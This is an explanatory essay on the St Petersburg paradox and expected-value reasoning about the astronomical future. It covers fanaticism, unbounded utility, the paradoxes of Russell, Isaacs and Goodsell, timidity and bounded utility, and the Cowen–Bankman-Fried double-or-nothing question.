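# St Petersburg prospects and expected-value reasoning about the astronomical future

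## Expected value, total welfare and the St Petersburg game

A St Petersburg prospect is a gamble that can pay only finite amounts but is worth more than any amount it can pay. In decision theory, a "prospect" is any option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. The name comes from a coin-tossing game that began as an eighteenth-century puzzle about money. Many philosophers are drawn to the view that an outcome is as good as the total welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, and also to the view that a gamble is as good as the average of its outcomes, weighted by probability. If both views are right and the future might hold an astronomical number of people, there is no obvious limit to how much could be at stake. Gambles with the structure of the St Petersburg game then arise in ethics too, and principles that nearly everyone finds plausible conflict in these cases.

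### The game

The player flips a fair coin until it comes up heads. If that happens on flip n, the prize is 2^n dollars: $2 for heads on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third. The chance that the first heads comes on flip n is 1/2^n. A prospect's expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, and here every term comes to the same thing:

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

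The expected payoff is infinite, but the player wins $2 half the time and no more than $4 three-quarters of the time.

We can show that the St Petersburg game is worth more than any finite sum without adding up an infinite series. Suppose the casino pays nothing if heads has not appeared after n flips. The expected value of this shortened game is the sum of n terms of $1 each, or n dollars, so a game of at most ten flips is worth $10 and a game of at most a million flips is worth $1 million. The full game never pays less than the shortened one and sometimes pays more, so it is worth more than n dollars, however large n is. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Harris Nover gave this argument in 2006, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. The argument works without an infinite prize and assumes only that a finite game is worth its expected value and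 that an option is better than another if it never does worse and sometimes does better.

Nicolaus Bernoulli posed a version with dice in a letter of 1713. In a 1728 letter, Gabriel Cramér replaced the dice with a coin and proposed what is still the textbook answer. Sensible people, he wrote, value money by the use they can make of it, and twenty million coins are of no more use than ten million. He also considered a less extreme assumption, that the value of money grows with the square root of the amount. With his prizes of 1, 2, 4 and so on, the game is then worth about 2.9 coins. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, independently proposed that value grows with the logarithm of the amount. He published this in 1738 in the journal of the St Petersburg academy, which gave the game its name. On the logarithmic rule, and ignoring whatever the player already owns, the game with prizes of 2^n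 dollars is worth exactly $4.

This answer works for money, but only because people get less value from each additional dollar, and prizes that grow fast enough can offset that. If the player values dollars logarithmically, a prize of 2^(2^n) dollars on flip n makes every term of the sum the same size again. The mathematician Karl Menger pointed this out in 1934, and modern discussions state the prizes in units of value and leave open what they consist of.

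Lives are an obvious candidate. Totalism is the view that an outcome's value is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, so the billionth happy life adds exactly as much value as the first. Cramér's reply does not apply here, because the second billion lives are enjoyed by the people who live them, not by someone who already has the first billion. The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021) describes such a lottery in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*: it creates two happy lives if the first heads comes on the first toss, four if it comes on the second, eight if it comes on the third, and so on. A totalist who ranks gambles by expected value ranks this lottery above any guaranteed finite number of happy lives.

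### From huge numbers to fanaticism

The standard argument for longtermism relies on the same two assumptions, totalism and risk neutrality. Longtermism is the view that in many important decisions the best options are those that most improve the far future. Risk neutrality means ranking prospects by expected value alone, with no extra weight on bad or good outcomes.

Nick Bostrom gave a famous version in 2003. As Russell reports it, Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, could contain 10^23 biological humans. An existential catastrophe, one that wiped out humanity or permanently crippled its prospects, would eliminate all the welfare those people might have had. If the loss is that large, a risk-neutral totalist should sacrifice a great deal for a minute reduction in its probability. On Bostrom's "most conservative" estimate, a reduction of one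 part in 10^24 would do more good than saving a hundred thousand lives directly. This requires the future to hold more than 10^29 lives, since 10^29 × 10^-24 is 100,000. A population of 10^23 would reach that total in about a million generations. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians, and others have since tried to extend the conclusion to people who are not utilitarians.

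Russell finds the conclusion troubling because whoever makes this trade lets a hundred thousand people die and has a 99.9999999999999999999999 per cent chance of achieving nothing by it. But a high chance of achieving nothing is not in itself an objection. In Russell's example, Kayla has a cough that is almost certainly an allergy, but she skips her mother's birthday because her grandfather will be there and it might be COVID. She is right to do this, even though she will probably disappoint her mother without protecting anyone. The question is whether there is a limit to the trades that this reasoning can justify.

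Fanaticism is the claim that for any finite good and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is some larger finite good such that having that probability of getting the larger good is better than getting the smaller one for certain. For example, if fanaticism is true, a one-in-a-billion chance of some large enough number of happy lives is better than a thousand happy lives for certain. For a risk-neutral totalist, any number above a trillion is large enough. Other fanatics may require far more, and Russell stresses that giving up totalism or risk neutrality does not always avoid fanaticism. The usual ways to resist it are to limit how much any outcome can count or to treat very small probabilities as zero, but both have drawbacks.

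Stochastic dominance is a much less contentious principle. One prospect dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach some. Even theorists who reject risk neutrality generally accept that a dominating prospect is better. Suppose a second lottery has the same odds as Russell's but always pays one life fewer: 1, 3, 7 and so on, instead of 2, 4, 8. It is plainly worse, but comparing expected values does not show this, because both sums grow without limit. Russell's lottery does dominate it, though. Both lotteries are certain to yield at least one life, but Russell's is certain to yield at least two, while the other has only a one-half chance of doing so. Each has a one-half chance of yielding at least three. For at least four, the chances are one half and one quarter, and the pattern continues for higher numbers. Dominance depends only on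 how likely each level is, not on which coin flips produce it, and this matters a good deal in the paradoxes discussed later.

### Double or nothing with the Earth

Most people who know of risk neutrality about the fate of the world learned of it through Sam Bankman-Fried. In January 2022 he ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a leading donor in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with given resources. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him that month in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), an episode of Conversations with Tyler. After Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian in the manner of Jeremy Bentham, Cowen asked whether such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried answered, "Yes, that I feel very strongly about."

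Cowen then described a game with a 51 per cent chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

Bankman-Fried had two reservations. The two Earths would have to be in universes that do not interact, since otherwise humanity might have settled the second planet anyway and the prize would not be a true doubling. He also questioned how anyone would know that the offer was genuine. Setting these aside, he was willing to "take the pure hypothetical". Cowen pressed him: "Don't I just St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence?" Bankman-Fried replied that this would not necessarily happen: "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

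Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02 (0.51 × 2) and the chance that anything is left by 0.51.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths, if so | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 35 | 1 in 17 billion | 34 billion | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1 in 1.75 × 10^29 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 7.24 |

Ten rounds raise the expected value by 22 per cent but make annihilation nearly certain, and doubling the expected value takes 35 rounds. At every point, playing one more round has a higher expected value than stopping. But a player who always plays one more round loses everything with probability one, so the expected value of that policy is zero, which is worse than never playing.

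Cowen's label for the trap is slightly inaccurate. In the St Petersburg game, the player buys one ticket and wins at least the smallest prize. The puzzle is how much that ticket is worth, given that its expected value is infinite. In Cowen's game, the puzzle is when to stop. The expected value is finite for any fixed number of rounds, but it rises with each added round, so no number is best, and never stopping is the worst plan of all.

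The two are closely related, though. A player could commit to quitting at random, with a 1 per cent chance after each round. The game would then be sure to end with a finite number of Earths (zero about 99 times in 100). But each additional round adds more to the expected number of Earths than the one before, because 0.99 × 1.02 is greater than one, so the expected number is infinite. This player has a St Petersburg prospect, and a risk-neutral player would prefer it to any fixed number of rounds.

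When Cowen asked Bankman-Fried where his utilitarianism might fail, Bankman-Fried answered that infinities might be a problem. The mathematics works nicely, he said, "as long as all the numbers are finite". But Cowen's game causes trouble even though all its numbers are finite.

### Betting money and betting lives

FTX collapsed that November, and the thought experiment came up in its founder's criminal case. Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm Alameda Research, testified that he called himself "truly risk neutral". She said he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails if heads made it "more than twice as good", in the wording of The Block's *Inside the trial*. (At exactly twice as good, a risk-neutral person would be indifferent.) Judge Lewis Kaplan brought up the coin at the sentencing, where he gave him 25 years, and described a man who had weighed the risk of getting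 caught against the probability of large gains, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026 for reasons unrelated to his attitude to risk. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the court reasoned that he defrauded FTX's customers the moment he moved their money to Alameda, however sure he was that he could return it.

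The more useful criticism was about whether the good a donor does is proportional to the dollars donated. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had argued, in a passage quoted in *Risk neutrality in EA* (2022), that helping ten people is roughly ten times as good as helping one, so altruists can reasonably take risks that would be foolish with their own savings. Bankman-Fried extended this reasoning from people helped to dollars donated, on the grounds that the world's problems could absorb at least $100 billion before a donor ran short of good uses for it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in April 2022, wrote at the time that it was "totally rational" to prefer a 10 per cent chance of donating $15 billion to a certain $1 billion.

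Seven months later Wiblin (2022), in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, took this back. A 10 per cent chance of $15 billion is better than a sure $1 billion only if $15 billion does more than ten times as much good. Wiblin doubted that it would in the neglected fields Bankman-Fried cared about, because so much money would at least double their funding and the last grants would go to mediocre projects. He would keep the billion, but he would still give up a sure $1 million for a 10 per cent chance of $15 million, because even $15 million would add less than 1 per cent to those fields' funding. He also noted that a foundation that bets its whole endowment and loses can end up below zero, because it leaves organisations and careers stranded. One commenter thought there would still be enough good uses for the billions to justify the risk, and Wiblin granted that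 this was arguable.

Aaronson, in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the geometry of conscience*, wished someone had talked the young Bankman-Fried into weighting money logarithmically. Constantin, in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, went further and argued that Bankman-Fried had misunderstood the mathematics of repeated bets. The Kelly criterion sets the share of one's funds to stake on each bet, which is 2 per cent for an even-money bet with a 51 per cent chance of winning. Bankman-Fried treated the rule as advice for people who value money logarithmically, but Constantin replied that it needs no such assumption. Over a long enough run of independent bets, the Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up richer than anyone who stakes a different share, while someone who stakes everything each time almost certainly ends up with nothing.

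She said the all-in bettor has a higher expected value because the calculation counts wins of probability zero. A reader pointed out that this can't be right, because an event of probability zero adds nothing to an expectation. Her practical point still holds, but the advantage after any given number of rounds comes from an unbroken winning streak, which has a tiny but positive probability.

None of this helps much with Cowen's game. Kelly's remedy is to stake only a small share, but every round of Cowen's game stakes the whole world. The argument that extra money does less good once the best projects are funded does not apply to a second Earth either. Someone could value Earths logarithmically, but having no Earths would then be infinitely bad, so they would refuse even a single round with a 99.99 per cent chance of winning.

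Cowen thinks nobody should play. He said so in July 2022, when he put the bet to the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation (Ep. 156)*. MacAskill shared this intuition. He would keep one galaxy full of bliss rather than take an even chance of twenty billion flourishing galaxies. But he found the refusal hard to defend. A single round at 51 to 49 involves no minuscule probabilities, so a rule for ignoring them would not help. To refuse on principle, one would have to hold that the future as it stands is already close to the greatest value anything could have, which seemed to him hard to maintain.

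Cowen's blunter explanation was that utilitarian reasoning works for middle-sized questions such as rent control but fails at very large scales, where people cannot help being partial to what they already have. MacAskill asked at what scale it stops working. If it is right to take an even chance of saving ten lives over saving one for sure, he saw no reason for the answer to change at a thousand lives, or a million, or a billion. He said he would want better odds than 51 to 49, though, because he gives some weight to moral views other than utilitarianism. Cowen then offered him odds of 90 to 10, played two hundred times, which would leave about a one in 1.4 billion chance that anything survives.

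## The contradictions that unbounded value produces

Someone who shares Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk can accept everything Cowen said about the double-or-nothing game and still deny that it is a reason to stop playing. A contradiction is harder to dismiss. If value has no upper limit and a single gamble can have infinitely many possible outcomes, several principles that seem obvious cannot all be true.

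### A ticket with no fair price

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes Lin, who is bidding for a ticket to the St Petersburg game. She values every dollar equally, can rank any two options and accepts the assumptions behind Hájek and Nover's argument from shortened games, so the ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum.

The St Petersburg game is worth more than any finite sum, but an infinite price would still be too high. Suppose Lin already has something she values above every finite sum, such as an infinite amount of money or true love. The game always pays a finite prize, so if she trades what she has for a ticket, she is certain to end up with something she likes less. No price lies between the finite and the infinite, because anything worth more than each finite sum is worth more than all of them. The only fair exchange for a ticket would be another gamble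 of the same kind.

No outcome, even a newly invented one, could be worth exactly as much as the St Petersburg ticket. By contrast, a bet that pays $1 if a die lands on six is worth a sixth of a dollar to Lin, and although no coin has that value, someone could mint one. The lack of any outcome equal to the ticket is a problem for theorists who hope to give the game a value from a richer number system, with many sizes of infinity, and then calculate as usual, because getting any such value for certain would be either better or worse than the ticket.

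### Lin's wasted trip

A missing price is awkward for theorists, but it does Lin no harm. Her preferences get her into trouble when she can learn things.

Lin wins her ticket, A. A stranger in another town offers her $100 plus ticket B, which is for a separate game with its own coin, in exchange for ticket A. The two tickets have identical odds, so the swap would leave her $50 ahead after paying $50 for the round trip, and she sets off. When she arrives, she sees that someone has just played the B game. The first heads came on the fourth flip, so ticket B pays $16. The stranger's offer is now worth $116, but her own unplayed ticket is still worth more than any finite sum, so she refuses the swap and goes home $50 poorer.

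Lin would have refused to trade whether B had paid $16 or any other amount, and she could have worked this out before she left. If she had stayed at home, she would have had the same ticket and an extra $50.

A more far-sighted Lin would predict her change of mind and stay put, but Russell and Isaacs describe a second case, in which the stranger is coming to her. The stranger will tell her what ticket A has paid, then offer her B in exchange for A plus $100. Lin knows she will accept once she hears A's result, whatever it is. Beforehand, the trade looks to her like throwing away $100, so she pays $50 to cancel the meeting. She could have kept the $50 by holding the meeting and refusing the trade.

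Her preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies to any question whose possible answers can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, perhaps without end, and each have some positive probability. If one option is at least as good as another given every answer, it is at least as good now, which is a principle of reflection. If it is also strictly better given some answer, it is strictly better now. Lin prefers B given any answer to the question of how ticket A will turn out, so by the principle she should prefer B now. But she prefers A given any answer to the question of how B will turn out, so she should also prefer A now, which is inconsistent with preferring B.

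In 1954 Leonard Savage made the Sure Thing Principle, the version for questions with finitely many answers, a foundation of standard decision theory. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting it support the countable version equally well. People who violate either version can foreseeably end up with something worse than an option they passed over. They will sometimes pay to avoid information, or reject the advice of a friend who shares their values and initial beliefs but has since learned more. It is hard to see why any of this should become acceptable when a question has infinitely many answers, as "What will I see if I look out of the window?" arguably does.

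### Eve's apple and the forgetful gambler

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) had already defended people in Lin's position. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave Eden. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1, since adding one piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one. The same is true of every other piece, but if she takes them all, she loses Eden. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that in infinite cases rationality does not always require people to choose their dominant options.

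Russell and Isaacs reply that Lin's case is different because Lin had a plan that no other plan beat, which was to stay at home. Whatever Eve plans to do, some other plan would be better, so we can hardly blame her for picking a plan that isn't the best.

The other defence is that a rational player can lose money if she cannot commit to her future choices. Suppose officials have drawn the values of two lottery tickets, with odds such that a player who learns either value will expect the other ticket to be worth more. They tell her the first value and let her pay a cent to have the difference between the tickets added to her account (or subtracted, if the other ticket is worth less). Then they erase her memory of that value, tell her the second one, and offer the same exchange in reverse. She expects to gain by paying each time, but the exchanges cancel out and she loses two cents. Arntzenius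 and colleagues see no irrationality in this: "For how can the reasoning at either round be faulted?" In their view, she loses only because she cannot bind her future self.

But if this excuse works, it also works for people who violate Savage's finite principle, since each of their choices can look reasonable at the time too. So it gives no reason to keep the finite principle and drop the countable one. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) also argues that the excuse has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and that we should reject it.

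I think this is a good reply to anyone who accepts Savage's principle for the usual reasons. Theorists who reject even the finite principle can ignore it, and Russell and Isaacs say that such people are not their target. The countable principle is still the weakest premise, because so much of what it rules out looks harmless. Suppose Methuselah says that, for any chance above zero, there is some number of extra years for which he would take that chance over a certain dollar. This sounds sensible, but it puts him in Lin's position unless some finite lifespan is infinitely better to him than a dollar. Russell and Isaacs find similar examples about saving lives even more persuasive, and they write, "To be honest, we're not sure what to think."

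In his dissertation, *Unbounded Utility* (2023), the philosopher Zachary Goodsell gives up the countable principle instead. He calls it "shocking" that one gamble can be better than another even though the other would be better given any result of the first, but he accepts this as a consequence of unbounded value. He argues there and in a later article, *Decision theory unbound* (2024), that a largely orthodox decision theory can be kept despite this.

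### Endless growth, not infinite value

Russell and Isaacs show that some infinite values are harmless. Their condition, Limitedness, is that there is no endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before. Compared with staying at home, for example, an outing to the aquarium is at least twice as good as one to the park if a coin flip between the aquarium and home is at least as good as the park for certain. Limitedness and a finite independence principle much like Savage's are together exactly what a person needs to avoid Lin's troubles. Taking Bankman-Fried's coin flip violates Limitedness if, for every possible world, there is another more than twice as good.

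Maggie, on the other hand, satisfies it. The aquarium, the park and home are her only possible outcomes, and she thinks the aquarium infinitely better than the park, so she would take any chance of it, however small, over a certain trip to the park. If she starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance of the park, she can double it nine times before another doubling would take it above 100%. She can then move to a one-in-a-million chance of the aquarium, which is infinitely better, and double that 19 times. After that, nothing is twice as good as what she has. A smaller starting chance would allow more doublings, but never infinitely many.

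An endless sequence of outcomes containing two happy lives, then four, then eight, and so on would violate the condition, even though every number in the sequence is finite. An endless sequence in which each outcome is infinitely better than the last would also violate it.

### The same chances for everyone

Lin's problem is about one person's preferences, but a contradiction also arises in ethics when we add up the welfare of different people. Goodsell (2020), in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, proves that stochastic dominance conflicts with a very weak principle called Anteriority. Anteriority is the principle that two prospects are equally good if they offer every possible person the same chances of existing and of each level of welfare. If all that matters is how people's lives go, it is hard to see what could make one of these prospects better than the other.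 Both totalists and people who give priority to the worst off can accept Anteriority.

In his example, God tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and counts the tosses, n. God then presses either a red or a blue button, with equal probability. The representative of Saturn has set the blue button to create 2^n people on Saturn, and you must choose which button will create 2^n people on Jupiter. All these people would be equally happy. If you choose red, exactly one planet gets new people, whereas if you choose blue, either both do or neither does. No possible person's chance of existing depends on your choice, so by Anteriority the two options are equally good.

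They are (C) and (D) in a chain of six prospects. In the table, "or" separates two equally likely cases, and the pattern continues for three tosses, four tosses and so on.

| Prospect | One toss (chance 1/2) | Two tosses (chance 1/4) | Why it is as good as the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | 2 Jovians | 4 Jovians | |
| (B) | 2 Jovians or 2 Jovians | 4 Jovians or 4 Jovians | Same odds, with each case split in two |
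| (C) | 2 Jovians or 2 Saturnians | 4 Jovians or 4 Saturnians | Equally happy people replace some of the Jovians |
| (D) | nobody, or 2 Jovians and 2 Saturnians | nobody, or 4 Jovians and 4 Saturnians | Anteriority |
| (E) | nobody or 4 Jovians | nobody or 8 Jovians | Equally happy Jovians replace the Saturnians |
| (F) | nobody | 4 Jovians | Same odds, regrouped |

The last step works because the chances of creating nobody in (E), 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on, add up to one half. The chain therefore implies that (A) is exactly as good as (F). But they differ only in that, with probability one half, (A) creates two happy people and (F) creates nobody. If two extra happy people make the world better, (A) dominates (F).

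The other premises are modest. "Equally good" must be transitive, and replacing a person with someone equally well off must not change the value of an outcome. There must be infinitely many possible people, though only finitely many exist in any one outcome, and a prospect must be able to have infinitely many outcomes. Finally, adding two people must make some world better or worse, as adding two people with horrific lives would. The step from (C) to (D) is by far the weakest, so Goodsell rejects Anteriority.

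He does not reject expected value, and his proof assumes neither totalism nor unbounded value. Bounding value would solve Lin's problem, but the contradiction involving Anteriority would remain even if each additional person added less value than the last and the value of the world approached a limit.

Without Anteriority, it does matter which button you choose. For happy people, the rest of the chain makes (C) better than (D), so you should choose red, and to work this out you need to know what Saturn's representative did. Derek Parfit objected to one version of the view that we should maximise average welfare, on the grounds that whether to have children could then depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Goodsell's example can be moved to ancient Egypt with small changes, so this well-known objection is no longer decisive.

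Goodsell considers keeping Anteriority only for prospects in which finitely many possible people have a chance of existing. This is consistent with his other premises, but totalists still have a problem with just two people. Ann and Bob are both certain to exist, and the numbers are their levels of welfare:

| | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (I) Ann, Bob | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | … |
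| (I) Total | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | … |
| (II) Ann, Bob | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 8, 2 | 2, 8 | … |
| (II) Total | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 | … |

In both prospects, Ann and Bob each have a one-half chance of welfare 2, a one-quarter chance of 4, a one-eighth chance of 8 and so on. Even the restricted principle therefore implies that the two prospects are equally good, but the total in (II) is higher by 2 in every column. Unlike the main proof, this one requires totalism. It also requires that there be no limit on how good a single life can be.

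### Two galaxies and a bonus coin

The surplus of 2 comes from a construction in Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's 2009 paper, *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*. They arranged two gambles, each with the same odds as the St Petersburg game, so that together they always pay 2 more than two copies of the game. If gambles with the same odds were always worth the same, this guaranteed surplus would be worth nothing. Seidenfeld and colleagues concluded that people with unbounded values cannot always be indifferent between gambles with the same odds.

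Russell uses a version of their proof to argue against separability, the principle that the ranking of two prospects does not depend on what happens in places and times that neither affects. He subtracts one life from every prize in the two gambles, which cancels the surplus. Let W be his original lottery, which gives 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives, and let X and Y be lotteries with the same odds that give 1, 3, 7 and so on. W dominates both. Suppose one lottery runs here and another in a distant galaxy. By separability, W in both places is better than X here and W there, which is better than X here and Y there.

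Russell's three lotteries, W, X and Y, all depend on the same St Petersburg flips, and X and Y also depend on one bonus coin. If the bonus coin lands heads, X yields one life and Y yields one life fewer than twice what W yields. If it lands tails, X and Y swap outcomes.

| | Heads, n = 1 | Heads, n = 2 | Heads, n = 3 | Tails, n = 1 | Tails, n = 2 | Tails, n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
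| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| W + W | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X and Y each still have a one-half chance of yielding 1, a one-quarter chance of yielding 3 and a one-eighth chance of yielding 7. But in every state, X and Y together produce the same number of happy lives as two copies of W. If only the number of happy lives matters, two copies of W cannot be better than X and Y together, yet separability and stochastic dominance imply that they are.

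Seidenfeld and colleagues would drop the part of stochastic dominance that makes gambles equally good when they give the same odds of each outcome. Russell thinks this is untenable, because it could then matter morally whether a lottery starts counting from the bonus coin or from the flip after it. He finds it even less plausible to deny that an option is better when it is sure to turn out better. The remaining premises are separability and the assumption that only numbers matter. Totalists are committed to that assumption when comparing equally happy lives, so for them separability is the weakest premise. Without it, they must accept that whether to choose W or X here can depend on which lottery is running in another galaxy.

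One can question the assumption about numbers, but Russell shows that the weaker assumption that sufficiently large improvements far away can always make up for losing what is good nearby is enough to produce the contradiction. One might deny this weaker assumption by holding that a galaxy can become so full of value that no number of extra happy lives there would compensate for losses here.

### Gambles with finitely many outcomes

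A risk-neutral totalist faces none of these contradictions if every prospect has finitely many outcomes. Expected total welfare is then the sum of each possible person's expected contribution, so prospects that give everyone the same chances have equal value. A lottery in a distant galaxy adds the same amount to both options in any comparison. A prospect's expected value is also a weighted average of its expected values given each possible answer to a question, so an option that is at least as good given every answer is at least as good overall.

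The contradiction in Russell's lotteries disappears when the prizes are capped. Suppose the coin is flipped at most ten times, and all three lotteries award nothing if it never lands heads. W's largest prize is then 1,024 lives and X's is 2,047, so W no longer dominates X, and both have an expected value of exactly 10 lives. W dominates X in the endless game because X has no largest prize there.

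So the three results do not refute Bostrom's case for reducing existential risk, at least if he compares finitely many outcomes. They also do not refute fanaticism on their own, because fanaticism only compares a sure thing with a gamble that has two outcomes.

The problem still affects some finite comparisons, though. Anyone who accepts the Countable Sure Thing Principle must also accept Limitedness. However fast a sequence of ever larger happy populations grows, there must then be a point at which it is better to keep the current population than to take an even chance of the next one or nothing. This choice involves only two possible outcomes. Restricting the principles to finite gambles also has a drawback. Russell points out that a separability principle for finite gambles is consistent with stochastic dominance, but the natural reason for believing it is that distant events we can't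 affect are irrelevant. That reason applies equally to infinite gambles, where the principle fails.

Real choices may also have infinitely many possible outcomes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the St Petersburg game, arguing that anyone who offers it is lying about the size of their bank. Goodsell replies in his dissertation that nobody has to guarantee the prizes. The expected value can still be infinite if the chance of receiving a prize falls slowly enough as the prizes grow, and no bank is needed if the prizes are future lives.

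A gamble can have infinitely many outcomes and still have a finite expected value. A game that pays n dollars, rather than 2^n, when the first heads comes on flip n has no largest prize, but its expected value is just $2. A commenter on the forum post *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* suggests that unbounded values are acceptable if extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. Whether the chances of ever larger futures fall fast enough is partly a question for physics, and Goodsell does not want decision theory to depend on the answer.

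## Ways out and what each costs

Gambles with finitely many outcomes avoid those contradictions but still pose a difficult choice. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of winning it by 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 swaps, the prize is 10^50,000 years, but the chance of winning it is less than one in 10^21, so the person will almost certainly die straight away.

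Beckstead and Thomas call it timidity to refuse such a swap no matter how large the new prize is. Accepting every swap leads to what they call recklessness, which is another name for fanaticism. The only other option is to deny that betterness is transitive, so that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Changing the numbers doesn't avoid this choice, because anyone who is never timid will accept some fixed percentage cut in the probability at every step if the prize grows enough. Enough of these cuts make the probability as low as we like.

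A timid person might say that the prize was already enormous, so even a small cut in its probability is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas reply with a case in which no step loses much. A raffle has a one-in-ten chance of triggering a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. A new mechanism would save 10,000 but has a 1 per cent failure rate, and if it fails it still saves 999. That is surely an improvement. The next design saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. After a thousand redesigns, the mechanism saves 10^1003 lives, or nobody if it fails. Someone who would not accept a 1 per cent cut in the original chance, however large the prize, has to reject one of these redesigns, even though each saves at most one fewer life than the design before it.

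### A ceiling on value

The usual way to be timid is to adopt a bounded utility function, a scale with an upper limit that is used to weigh outcomes under risk. For example, let u(v) = v/(v + 10), where v is the number of happy lives in billions. Utility rises with every extra life but never reaches 1. Ten billion lives for sure have a utility of 10/20, or 0.5. A 40 per cent chance of any number of lives, with none otherwise, has an expected utility below 0.4, so no prize is large enough to make the gamble better than the sure ten billion.

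The right choice also depends on people nobody can affect. If another 90 billion people in a distant galaxy will live whatever we do, the safe option brings the total to 100 billion, with a utility of 100/110, or 0.909. The gamble leaves a 60 per cent chance of 90 billion, which has a utility of 0.9, and a 40 per cent chance of 90 billion plus the prize. Its expected utility approaches 0.54 + 0.4 = 0.94 as the prize grows, and exceeds the safe option's at a prize of about 30 billion lives.

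The ceiling also gives less protection against long odds as the world gets better. If nobody else exists, ten billion lives cover half the distance to the ceiling, so a gamble needs more than an even chance of success to be better than a certain ten billion lives. If 90 billion other people exist, the same ten billion lives cover one-eleventh of the remaining distance, and a 10 per cent chance of a large enough prize is better. If ten trillion others exist, a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a prize is enough.

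Timid views can require strange caution even at fifty-fifty odds. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would bring someone very close to the maximum utility. One fair coin toss gives them ten billion such years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives them 10^80 happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. Bounded utility favours the first, because the extra years add almost nothing and the extra hour of misery still counts.

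Russell describes a bounded theory that at least avoids the dependence on distant galaxies. It gives nearby and distant events separate utilities, each with its own ceiling, and adds them together, so the 90 billion contribute the same amount to both options. But this caps the value a galaxy can contain, which a totalist can't accept because it makes the value of a life depend on where it is.

### Ignoring small chances

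Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that we treat very small probabilities as zero, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently revived the idea. Smith argues that people with limited time and computing power can't assign perfectly precise probabilities, so any sensible rule must tolerate small errors. If we may ignore outcomes of probability zero, we may also ignore those that are close enough to it. (In the version Smith prefers, the threshold drops below the least likely outcome whenever there are finitely many, so it deals with the St Petersburg game but leaves fanaticism alone.)

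A fixed threshold makes too much depend on how we describe the outcomes. If the threshold is one in a billion, we can divide a guaranteed year of happy life into a trillion slightly different years, each too unlikely to count. Beckstead and Thomas repair the idea by ignoring the best and worst tails of a prospect, up to some total probability, except to break ties. But then helping 10^80 people with a probability just below the threshold is no better than helping one person with a probability just above it. A gamble slightly above the threshold can also still be better than any sure good, even though it is hardly more likely to succeed than one slightly below.

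### Wilkinson's defence

Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that we should accept the fanatical conclusion. Wilkinson doesn't trust the intuition against it, because people handle small probabilities badly. When researchers described a medical operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm, many respondents thought it no worse than an operation with no risk. He also uses Smith's point about tolerance to argue against ignoring small probabilities. If we may ignore probabilities below some threshold, the same tolerance should let us ignore those below twice the threshold, then three times, and so on until we may ignore every probability.

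His positive case includes a dilemma about scale. On the bounded scale above, a 40 per cent chance of 100 billion lives is better than a sure one billion (0.36 against 0.09). If the numbers of lives are ten times larger, the sure ten billion is better than a 40 per cent chance of a trillion (0.5 against 0.396). The two choices have the same structure, and totalism has no natural unit of value that could explain why the ranking should reverse.

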